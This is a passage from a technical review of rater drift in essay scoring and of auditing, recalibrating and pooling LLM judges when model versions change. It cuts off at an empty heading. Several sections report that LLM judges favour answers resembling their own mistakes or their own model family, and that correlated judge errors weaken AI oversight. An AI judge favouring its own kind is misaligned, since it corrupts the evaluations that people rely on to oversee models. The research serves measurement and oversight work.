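A programme can correct raters' scores instead of changing the raters, but it must keep its estimates of their severity up to date. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied such corrections in the clinical skills examination for US medical licences. According to Park's review, the corrections worked within a similar period or over one to two months, but after five or six months they were ineffective and could make the scores worse.

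Over longer periods, turnover among raters matters too. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) follows the raters of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable, so one year's figures predicted the next year's poorly. The group was more stable when most of its members stayed than when many newcomers joined at once.

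Rater drift doesn't always affect candidates' results much. In *Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) examined three consecutive rounds of a test used in several American states, measuring raters' severity against answers that experts had already scored. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and scoring of short English answers became slightly harsher. Essay scoring became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

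Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that the cumulative effect of drift was less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. This is good evidence that a well-run programme can keep drift small, although the researchers worked for Measurement Incorporated, which scores tests. The figure is also a net effect, so drifts in opposite directions could have partly cancelled out.

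A different statewide test gave a less reassuring result. Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, compared about 1,200 pupils from one year with about 2,000 from the next, and used a rescoring of the first year's test to adjust for the raters. In the writing results, the adjustment moved some pupils to a different proficiency level. The raters had not become consistently harsher or more lenient across grades and subjects, so a single correction for the whole programme would not have worked.

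A change in severity may also be the least harmful kind of drift. In Park's simulations, it had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into score levels, while changes in how well raters told good essays from bad ones had a larger effect. A model can correct for a rater who marks everything half a point low, but it can't recover distinctions the rater no longer makes.

### When recent scores influence the next one

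In testing, an anchor is a fixed point for comparing scores. Psychologists use "anchoring" differently, to mean the tendency of a judgment to move towards a recently seen number. The scores a rater has just given can similarly affect the next one. Researchers call this assimilation when the next score moves towards the recent ones, and contrast when it moves away.

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017) examines 88 raters who marked 67,500 short English essays for university entrance in a Chinese province. A computer distributed the essays at random. On a 20-point scale, an essay that followed nine high scores got 1.8 points more than a similar essay with no high scores among the previous nine. Nine high scores in a row were very rare, but having four among the previous nine, rather than one, was associated with an increase of about 0.6 points. The effect varied greatly between raters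 and was weaker in experienced raters and in those whose scores agreed better with their colleagues'.

A gradual change in a rater's severity could produce a similar pattern, because the rater would give a run of high scores during a lenient hour. But in the study, errors on neighbouring essays were roughly independent, which is evidence against that explanation. The paper also cites 2011 research by Attali in which professional raters showed less assimilation when more time passed between essays, which is consistent with a short-lived influence from the previous score.

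Several older experiments found contrast instead. In a 1975 experiment, college students gave the same mediocre essays higher marks after reading poor essays than after reading good ones. The 2017 paper suggests that inexperienced raters deliberately compare essays, while professionals working quickly through similar ones judge them almost automatically. Either effect could distort a check that uses benchmark essays. If a programme presents all its benchmarks in one block, part of the measured drift may come from their order, so scattering them among the ordinary essays is safer.

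### Trend scoring and equating

Testing organisations compare two years directly through trend scoring, in which this year's raters score last year's answers again. The answers haven't changed, so a systematic change in their scores should come from the raters. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* documents that NAEP had answers from 2012 scored again for its 2020 reading test of nine-year-olds.

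Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, followed these steps with a licensing test for new teachers in the United States:

1. They randomly selected about 500 people who had taken the test on an earlier occasion.
2. They mixed those people's written answers with the new candidates' answers.
3. The new raters scored both sets under the same rules. Two raters scored each answer from 0 to 3, and an expert settled any difference of more than one point.
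4. Each of the 500 people now had a score from the old raters and one from the new raters. The team used these to convert scores on the new scale into scores on the old one, which is called equating.

A simple form of equating matches the average and the spread of the two sets of scores. Suppose the 500 people averaged 70 with a standard deviation of 10 under the old raters, and 67 with a standard deviation of 8 under the new ones. A new score $x$ then converts to

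$$y = 70 + \frac{10}{8}(x - 67)$$

A new score of 67 becomes 70, and a new score of 75 becomes 80. The formula corrects for both the new raters' severity and their tendency to bunch scores together.

This kind of equating can't correct a change in what raters reward. If the old raters valued sound arguments and the new ones value length, the two sets of scores could still have the same average and spread. The conversion would then leave every score unchanged, even though different people would pass. A low correlation between the old and new scores for the same answers would be a warning sign.

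Rescoring is expensive, so Liao and colleagues tested cheaper alternatives against the full procedure. Skipping the rescoring, which meant assuming that standards had not changed, produced large errors. They also compared the two groups of candidates only on the multiple-choice questions, which no human rater scores. This left an error of more than half a point on a test with a maximum of about 114, even though multiple-choice questions made up 70% of the total score. Having one rater rescore each old answer instead of two gave similar results, but converted scores tended to be too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones.

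### How agreement rates and t-tests mislead

After raters rescore the old answers, testing organisations commonly check for drift by comparing the average old and new scores with a paired t-test, or by counting how often the two sets of scores match. Both results depend on which answers they chose to rescore.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), illustrate this with a two-point scale. Suppose scoring is so unreliable that half the answers that first got a 1 get a 2 when rescored, and half those that first got a 2 get a 1. The new raters behave the same way in every row of this table, but the sample of 100 old answers differs.

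| Answers first given 1 | Answers first given 2 | Old average | New average | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10 | 90 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Raters became harsher |
| 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Raters became more lenient |

The t-statistics for the last two samples have absolute values of 6.83 and 4.66, far above the usual cutoff of about 2. The apparent drift comes from regression to the mean. An answer with the top score can only stay there or fall, and an answer with the bottom score can only stay there or rise. The same thing would happen if the original raters scored the answers again. Real raters are more reliable than this, so the problem is milder with them, but it remains.

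Agreement rates depend on the sample too. Suppose raters agree on 90% of weak essays and 60% of middling ones. A sample with equal numbers of each gives 75% agreement, while one with four weak essays for every middling one gives 84%, even though no rater has changed. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found that reweighting the sample corrects the expected value of both statistics but that the usual significance tests may still be unreliable.

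NCES expects agreement between raters to approach 100% on a simple two-point mathematics question, but considers 60% acceptable on a complex writing question with a six-point scale. For trend scoring, it compares the agreement between years with the agreement between raters in the earlier year, rather than with a fixed target.

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy uses a similar baseline. It requires that two raters scored some answers on the original occasion. For example, the second rater might have given an average of 3.7 to the answers that the first rater gave a 4. If the new raters also average 3.7 on answers first given a 4, there is no sign of drift, even though their average is below 4. If they average 3.4, they have become harsher.

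The analyst repeats this for every score $k$ and combines the results. In one version, the combined statistic is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k(\bar{x}_k - \bar{y}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 s_k^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the average from the other original raters, $\bar{y}_k$ the average from the new raters, $s_k$ the standard error of the difference, and $w_k$ the weight for how common score $k$ originally was. With two equally common scores, differences of 0.3 and 0.1, and standard errors of 0.1, $E$ is 0.2/0.071, or about 2.8. That would be clear evidence of increased severity. In a large simulation with samples of 50 to 1,000 answers, this approach detected drift well and gave slightly fewer false alarms than expected, while the usual analysis was ineffective. The same reasoning applies when an organisation replaces one scoring program with another, and so to a change of LLM judge.

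### Scoring programs that learn from human raters

Testing organisations were using programs to score essays long before LLM judges existed. These programs, called scoring engines, learn from essays that people have already scored. They are the closest precedent in testing for a judge that inherits its predecessors' preferences.

Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, used data from a large writing test to examine how rater errors such as severity and central tendency affect a scoring engine trained on the raters' scores. They concluded that the engine may reproduce the errors. Engines learn to match the scores they are trained on, so if the raters gave every essay half a point too little, an engine that matched them perfectly would do the same. If they rarely used the top score, the engine would have few examples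 of it to learn from.

Raters' random mistakes should largely cancel out over thousands of essays, but a penalty for a visible feature of the text, such as informal language, won't if most raters apply it. Yue and Vance found a similar difference between isolated and systematic errors when language models did the judging.

A common way to check a scoring engine is to measure how well it agrees with human raters. If those raters come from the group that supplied the training scores, an engine that has copied the group's shared errors will still do well. Expert scores for a separate set of essays would be a better test, provided the experts don't share the raters' errors.

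Another approach is to clean the training data. In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim and colleagues (2018) collected essays and the comments that raters wrote to justify their scores. They used the comments to estimate how biased each rating was, found that rater bias plays an important role in automated scoring, and proposed leaving essays with suspect scores out of the training set. This method depends on bias showing in the comments. It would be hard to catch a rater who marks down informal essays but attributes every low score to weak argument.

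## Auditing and recalibrating LLM judges when versions change

LLM judges are easier to audit than human raters in one respect, because a developer can cheaply have the old and new judges score the same answers several times while both are available. But many judges run on a provider's servers, and the provider can change or withdraw a version at any time. The developer then has to work out what changed and whether adjusting the new scores will correct for it.

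### How severity changes between versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied methods from research on human raters to 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The models scored 977 student essays in Portuguese, written as practice for Brazil's ENEM examination, and 1,400 in English. Each model scored each essay at least three times, except that Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before it could score the English ones.

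On the ENEM scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B, the most lenient judge, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest, averaged 189 below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores fell between .47 and .56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because taking 100 points off every essay leaves it unchanged. A developer who picked a judge by its correlation with human scores therefore wouldn't know how lenient or harsh it was.

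The Portuguese human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't record who marked each essay, so the human baseline is uncertain, but the gaps between judges don't depend on it. Two trained raters marked each English essay, and they differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15–33%. The judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the raters', so their range was wider not only because there were eleven judges and two raters.

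Severity shifted in all five of the version changes that Sunkavalli examined, by more than chance would explain. The table shows each version's average distance from the human scores on the Portuguese essays. (Some shifts differ by a point from the subtraction because of rounding.)

| Version change | Old version | New version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
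| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher, so severity doesn't move in a consistent direction within a family. Sonnet 4.5 was about as severe as Qwen3 32B, at −55, and 133 points more lenient than its own successor, which is good evidence against treating severity as a family trait. Severity also depends on the instructions, since rewording the English rubric changed the order of the judges considerably, though rewording the Portuguese one didn't. Because all the judges ran on one hosting platform, changes in the software that serves the models could have contributed to the shifts.

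These results don't measure family preference, because students wrote all the essays and no judge scored text from its own model family. Two versions could differ by 133 points in severity, $c$, and still give their family's answers the same bonus, $b$.

Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction swapped 16 pairs in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a difference of only .029 in the agreement measure, and random corrections could produce differences of up to .107. The test could therefore have missed a modest effect. The second was "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with people stays the same. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases, so a team that tracked only agreement would often notice a new version, but it wouldn't learn whether the judge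 had become harsher or more lenient.

Averaging three scores per essay made the results steadier but didn't solve the problem either. The best judge's error was smaller than the gap between the two trained raters on only one of the four sets of English essays. An initial comparison suggested that the judges were at least as prone to the halo effect as trained raters, but a later one using the same essays for both suggested that the judges were less prone to it.

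### What calibration and monitoring can fix

The simplest recalibration compares a judge's scores with human scores on a set of anchor essays and adds the average difference to the judge's later scores. With 100 anchors, this reduced the judges' typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160, and with ten anchors it reduced the error to 167. Also matching the spread of the scores reduced the error to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges and the human markers disagreed about individual essays as well as the average.

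Measured against the human scores, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600. Calibration on 100 anchors cut this to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Total errors fell from 57% to 26% of essays, which is still too many to let the judge decide who passes.

A single correction for all essays may also be too crude. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Regression to the mean exaggerates this pattern, so Sunkavalli checked it on the English essays by sorting them by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern held clearly on two of the four sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the other.

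Monitoring worked better. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and compared the results with a paired t-test. The test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. Because Sunkavalli drew the essays at random, regression to the mean shouldn't distort this test the way it can distort trend scoring.

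The same human-scored essays can also correct comparisons over time. Without correction, a switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make a group of students appear to have lost 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 of these essays removed the false decline on average, with an error of about 13 points in either direction for a single calibration. A developer should save the old version's scores on the essays before switching, because the provider may retire that version, as happened with Sonnet 4.

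### Changes that an average score misses

A newer judge isn't necessarily a better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of answers with reference labels. Of 18 tests between neighbouring models, only two showed a reliable gain. Both were for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B, which raised accuracy on one set from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another set, the 32B model was no better than the 1.7B one. No MiniMax release clearly improved on the one before.

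Stronger judges were less biased, but still biased. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax M2.7's. These results cover only accuracy and a few known biases, so they can't show whether a new version has kept its predecessor's stylistic preferences.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked more closely at what changes. They compared neighbouring open-weight versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, whose weights they could hold fixed, on 348 machine-learning research proposals with known reviewer scores. They describe a judge's score roughly as

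$$s(y) = g\big(w \cdot z(y) + c\big)$$

where $z(y)$ is the judge's assessment of the answer on each criterion, $w$ is how much each criterion counts, $c$ is a constant like severity, and $g$ turns the total into a mark on the scale. A new version can change any of them.

If only the offset $c$ changes, the average score shifts but the ranking stays the same. If the weights $w$ change, some answers change rank. Suppose proposal A gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B gets 5 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by 6.5 to 6. If the new version gives soundness 70% of the weight, A wins by 6.8 to 5.9. A conversion table can't recover the new scores from the old totals, because the totals don't show how many points came from each criterion. If the scoring function $g$ becomes flat, nearly every answer gets the same score.

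Zhang and Yang found something close to each case. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, for weak and strong proposals alike. Gemma 4 was on average only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, with a confidence interval that included zero. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it still wrote a specific assessment of each one, and its lists of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, and the collapse didn't occur when the same model reviewed code.

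For Qwen and Gemma, the team also gave both versions the same extra facts about each proposal. This barely narrowed the gap, and irrelevant facts had about as much effect. That suggests differences in knowledge don't fully explain the gap, although the facts covered few of the defects the human reviewers had found.

The right response depends on the kind of change, so Zhang and Yang propose testing the judge with about 200 calls on anchor answers, including known good and bad ones.

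| Kind of change | Sign on the anchor set | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of resolution | More than half the answers get the same score, or good and bad ones get similar scores | Don't use the new judge |
| Rank reversal | The two versions' rankings differ more than repeated runs of either version do | Rescore the old answers or keep the old judge |
| Mean shift | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change | Calibrate |

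The team set the thresholds after seeing much of the data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one. The team concluded that both pairs needed calibration. For the GPT pair, calibration cut the share of changed decisions in a larger pool from 33% to 19%.

The rank test seems too sensitive as written. Rankings from the two Qwen versions had a correlation of 0.61, against 0.68 and 0.70 for repeated runs of each version. The test would therefore require rescoring, even though Zhang and Yang classify the Qwen change as mainly a mean shift. The GPT pair would also fail the test. A better test might measure how many additional decisions change, not just whether any do.

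Estimates of a shift based on anchors can also be too large or too small. On the anchors, Gemma 4 appeared stricter by 0.30 standard deviations, nearly three times the figure for ordinary proposals, and GPT-5.5 appeared stricter by 0.45, compared with 0.73 on ordinary proposals.

A change in ranking may be an improvement. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' ratings of soundness, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A developer who adjusted Gemma 4 until it ranked proposals as Gemma 3 did would lose that gain.

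### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Auditing is harder when a company uses an LLM judge to monitor a chatbot, because the answers change too. A fall in the scores could mean that the chatbot got worse or that the judge got harsher. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one of these anchors at regular intervals, for example after every five ordinary answers. As in trend scoring, a systematic change in the anchors' scores must come from the judge.

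With all scores between 0 and 1, let $y$ be the judge's score for an anchor and $h$ the human score. Li rescales the gap between them to

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

and takes the original judge's average gap over all the anchors, $q_0$, as the baseline. A running total starts at 1. To test whether the judge has become harsher, each new anchor score multiplies the total by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

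where $\lambda$ is a stake chosen from earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. Li runs ten such totals for one dataset, covering five qualities in two directions, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

Suppose the original judge agreed with people on average, so $q_0$ is 0.5, and a new version scores every anchor 0.1 lower. Then $g$ falls by 0.05. With a stake of 1, each anchor multiplies the total by 1.05, and the alarm sounds after 95 anchors. Real scores are noisier, which usually makes detection slower.

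If the chatbot alarm also sounds, the method attributes the change to the judge when the anchor alarm sounded first or sounds within a set number of answers afterward. In Li's tests, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 anchors, the method detected this change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and less frequent checks, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. When the judge's prompt was made stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every score, raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs with no change.

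This method is strong at detecting a change in a judge, but it can't detect a bias that was there from the start. People score the anchors, but $q_0$ and $g$ both subtract the same human scores, so those scores cancel on average and leave only the difference between the old judge and the new one. If both judges give a bonus for the same style, the method raises no alarm. Li also notes that pooling all topics makes the method less sensitive to a change confined to one topic, and that the human scores can go out of date as standards change.

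### When judges meet newer answers

A developer could keep the same judge permanently, but the answers it grades would still change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the correct verdict was known and family preference couldn't favor either answer.

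On mathematics problems, every judge trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones. Some of this drop could be because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A fairer comparison tests judges with different training data on the same answers. On the newer answers, judges trained on newer data always beat those trained on older data, by up to 7.6 percentage points for a judge based on Mistral 24B.

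Judges trained on newer answers had less trouble with older ones. They did nearly as well as judges trained on the older answers, and sometimes better. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers removed most of its disadvantage for two of the three base models. Judges of all kinds did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training.

A frozen judge can give stable scores on an old anchor set while becoming less accurate on answers from newer models. The anchor set therefore needs new answers from each generation, with reference scores that don't come from the judge. In these experiments, the reference scores came from known solutions, but for advice or essays, people would have to provide them.

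### Why recalibration keeps a shared bias

Recalibrating a new judge to match its predecessor removes differences between the two, but not errors they share. Suppose both judges add 4 points on a 100-point scale for a house style, such as opening with a summary and using bold headings, and the new judge also scores everything 10 points lower than the old one. Adding 10 points to the new judge's scores makes them match the old judge's, but an answer in the house style still scores 4 points higher than an equally good plain one.

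| | Plain answer | Answer in the house style |
|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 70 | 70 |
| Old judge | 70 | 74 |
| New judge | 60 | 64 |
| New judge, matched to the old one | 70 | 74 |

The developer sees that the new judge is 10 points lower on every anchor and adds 10. The two judges now agree perfectly, and the house style still gets its 4 points. A larger anchor set wouldn't help. In the formula for a judge's score, leaving out random error, the difference between the judges on any answer $y$ is

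$$s_{\text{new}}(y) - s_{\text{old}}(y) = (c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}) + (b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}})\,f(y)$$

When the two bonuses are equal, the last term is zero, so the bias cannot be detected from the difference, however many answers the judges score.

Matching can even bring back a bias that the new judge had mostly lost. Suppose the new judge adds only 1 point for the house style and scores the two answers 60 and 61. A careful developer might notice that it scores plain answers 10 points lower than the old judge did and styled answers 13 points lower, and correct each group separately. That would return the scores to 70 and 74. The more precise correction does more harm because it treats the old judge's bias as part of the standard.

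If developers repeated this at every version change, the first judge's bonus would persist no matter how much the later models differed. In the recursion for bias across generations, $\lambda$, the share passed on, would be 1 for the judges' scores.

Matching a new judge's average score to its predecessor's corrects for differences in severity, which matter less in training because GRPO largely cancels them. GRPO does not cancel a bonus that only some of the policy's answers earn, such as one for a particular style. A developer could therefore match every new judge's average to its predecessor's, see steady scores, and still train each successor to prefer the same style.

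### Exposing a shared bias with human scores

A developer can use human scores to detect the new judge's bonus for styled answers, but only by comparing the judge's error on plain answers with its error on styled ones. Suppose people give a plain answer and a styled answer 70 each, while the judge gives them 60 and 64. The judge's scores are 10 and 6 points too low, an average of 8. Adding 8 to every score gives 68 and 72, which corrects the average but leaves the 4-point bonus.

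The anchor set needs answers with and without the style, because a correction based on only one kind would give the other kind the wrong scores. If every anchor had the style, the judge would look 6 points too harsh. Adding 6 points would make the anchors match exactly but leave plain answers at 66 instead of 70. If no anchor had the style, the developer would add 10 points, and styled answers would get 74 instead of 70.

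The people scoring the anchors should also not see the judge's scores, which could pull theirs in the same direction. If they like the house style as the judge does, their scores will hide some or all of the judge's bonus for it. One way to check is to write the same content in both styles and ask experts whether the answers are equally good. This also avoids most of the noise from comparing answers on different subjects.

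That noise matters because a small bonus is harder to detect than a change in severity. Sunkavalli's calibrated judges were still typically off from the human scores by about 16% of the scale. If errors are 16 points on a 100-point scale, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 3.2 points with 50 answers in each style, so a 4-point bonus could easily be chance. With 200 in each, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Twenty essays may be enough to show that a judge has changed, but they can't rule out a bias of this size.

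Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how the Rasch model can do this kind of comparison. Nine language models rated social media comments for hatefulness on ten questions, for which thousands of people had already supplied ratings. The researchers kept each comment's position on the scale where the human ratings had put it, and added a term for the group that the comment targeted:

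$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta^{H} - \delta^{H} - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

The $H$ marks values fixed from the human ratings, and $\theta$ now stands for the comment's hatefulness. The new term, $\beta_{jm}$, is model $j$'s extra severity towards comments about group $m$. A developer could test for a style bonus by replacing the target groups with "plain" and "house style".

All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, and all had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their overall severity predicted. A scale based on the models' own ratings would have attributed some of that shared tendency to the comments themselves. The human ratings reveal the difference but don't establish who is right, since people may underrate hostility towards some groups. Severity again varied widely among models from the same provider.

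In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two LLM judges agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. They rejected 25–29% of the answers that people had accepted as valid alternatives, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. Adjusting one judge to match the other would have left most of those mistakes in place. Upgrading may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges' errors stayed correlated when the researchers moved to each vendor's higher tier.

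*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that agreement statistics can't show whether judges agree because they recognise quality or because they share a blind spot. *JABER* (2026) addresses this by jointly estimating whether a label is correct and whether the judges share a lasting bias, updating both estimates as new judgments arrive. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes.

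Choosing those examples takes some care, because different things are hard for people and for models to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human ratings and to ratings from 17 open-weight judges of the same 1,600 news summaries, then measured how far individual ratings strayed from the Rasch predictions. Even between expert raters and the larger judges, whose quality estimates correlated at 0.69, the correlation for which cases were hard was only 0.09. The judges had more difficulty than people in rating a summary's consistency with its source, and less in rating its coherence. Anchors chosen because human raters find them difficult could therefore miss many of the cases that the judges get wrong.

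## Mixing, rotating and checking judges by lineage

A developer who can't fully correct one judge's bias can try to dilute it by using several judges. In a panel, every judge scores each answer and the developer combines the scores. With rotation, one judge scores each answer, and the developer switches judges during a training run or between model generations. Either approach works only if the judges' mistakes and preferences differ enough to cancel out.

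### How many judges a panel is worth

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argued for replacing a single judge, usually GPT-4 at the time, with a panel. The panel it tested combined three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

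Pooling explains only part of this. Haiku alone reached 0.749, 0.894 and 0.873, and telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its lowest figure from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel had a clearer advantage in ranking models on chatbot prompts. Its ranking correlated with that of human voters at 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the voters ranked it fourth.

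How much a panel can help depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

Independent judges would need only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

members to achieve the same variance. Five judges with an error correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent judges. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is about 1.7.

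In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% versus 77.7% and 91.2% versus 88.7%. But a developer without human labels wouldn't know which member was best, so a panel can still protect against choosing a bad judge.

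Newer and stronger judges may be even less independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a reward-model benchmark. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes counted as only 1.4 independent votes. Ten votes from five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and counted as 3.5 to 3.8 independent votes.

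Errors in the answer key could explain part of that 0.56. If judges err independently on 4% of pairs, and the key is wrong on a separate random 4%, each judge would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, because wherever the key is wrong, every judge that gave the right answer would be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues showed that flipping labels at random barely changed the correlation among their small judges, but those judges make many more mistakes of their own, so a few bad labels matter less.

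Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. Kohli found an error correlation of about 0.44 within model families and 0.39 across them, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families. Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations for pairs of Gemini models (0.40) and pairs of leading models from different companies (0.42), but a correlation of 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight one. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

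Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges gave only about two effective votes. In small panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate but less similar ones raised a measure of diversity by 25–56% and the panel's accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. Finding these replacements required human labels.

A developer can also compare judges by their mistakes, whatever their ancestry. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on a measure of how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what chance would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The paper's version also uses the models' probabilities and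 distinguishes between different wrong answers.

Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to exam questions. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a panel of the best available judges will become less diverse over time.

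### What averaging does to a bias

Correlated errors reduce a panel's accuracy, but the bias it passes on depends on whether its judges share a preference. Suppose one judge in a panel of five adds 4 points for phrasing typical of its model family and the other four add nothing. The average rises by only 0.8 points, so the panel has removed most of the bias. If all five judges add 4 points for bold headings, the average rises by the full 4 points, as it would with fifty judges who shared that preference.

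Training judges to agree has the same limitation. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to pull ten judges' ratings towards their consensus without human labels. On 100 new prompts, this cut the disagreement between judges by roughly 60% and raised their average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. Consensus probably helped because some judges overrated their own answers while others underrated them. The team warns that the method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

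The simplified theorem offered in support of the method shows why. It assumes that each judge's bias moves part of the way towards the average bias, and proves that the total size of the biases can't rise. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 6, 4 and 2 points. Moving each halfway to the average gives 5, 4 and 3. A developer who measured only the judges' disagreement would see a large improvement, because it has halved, but the judges still overrate the model by 4 points on average.

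### Training with five judges under one rubric

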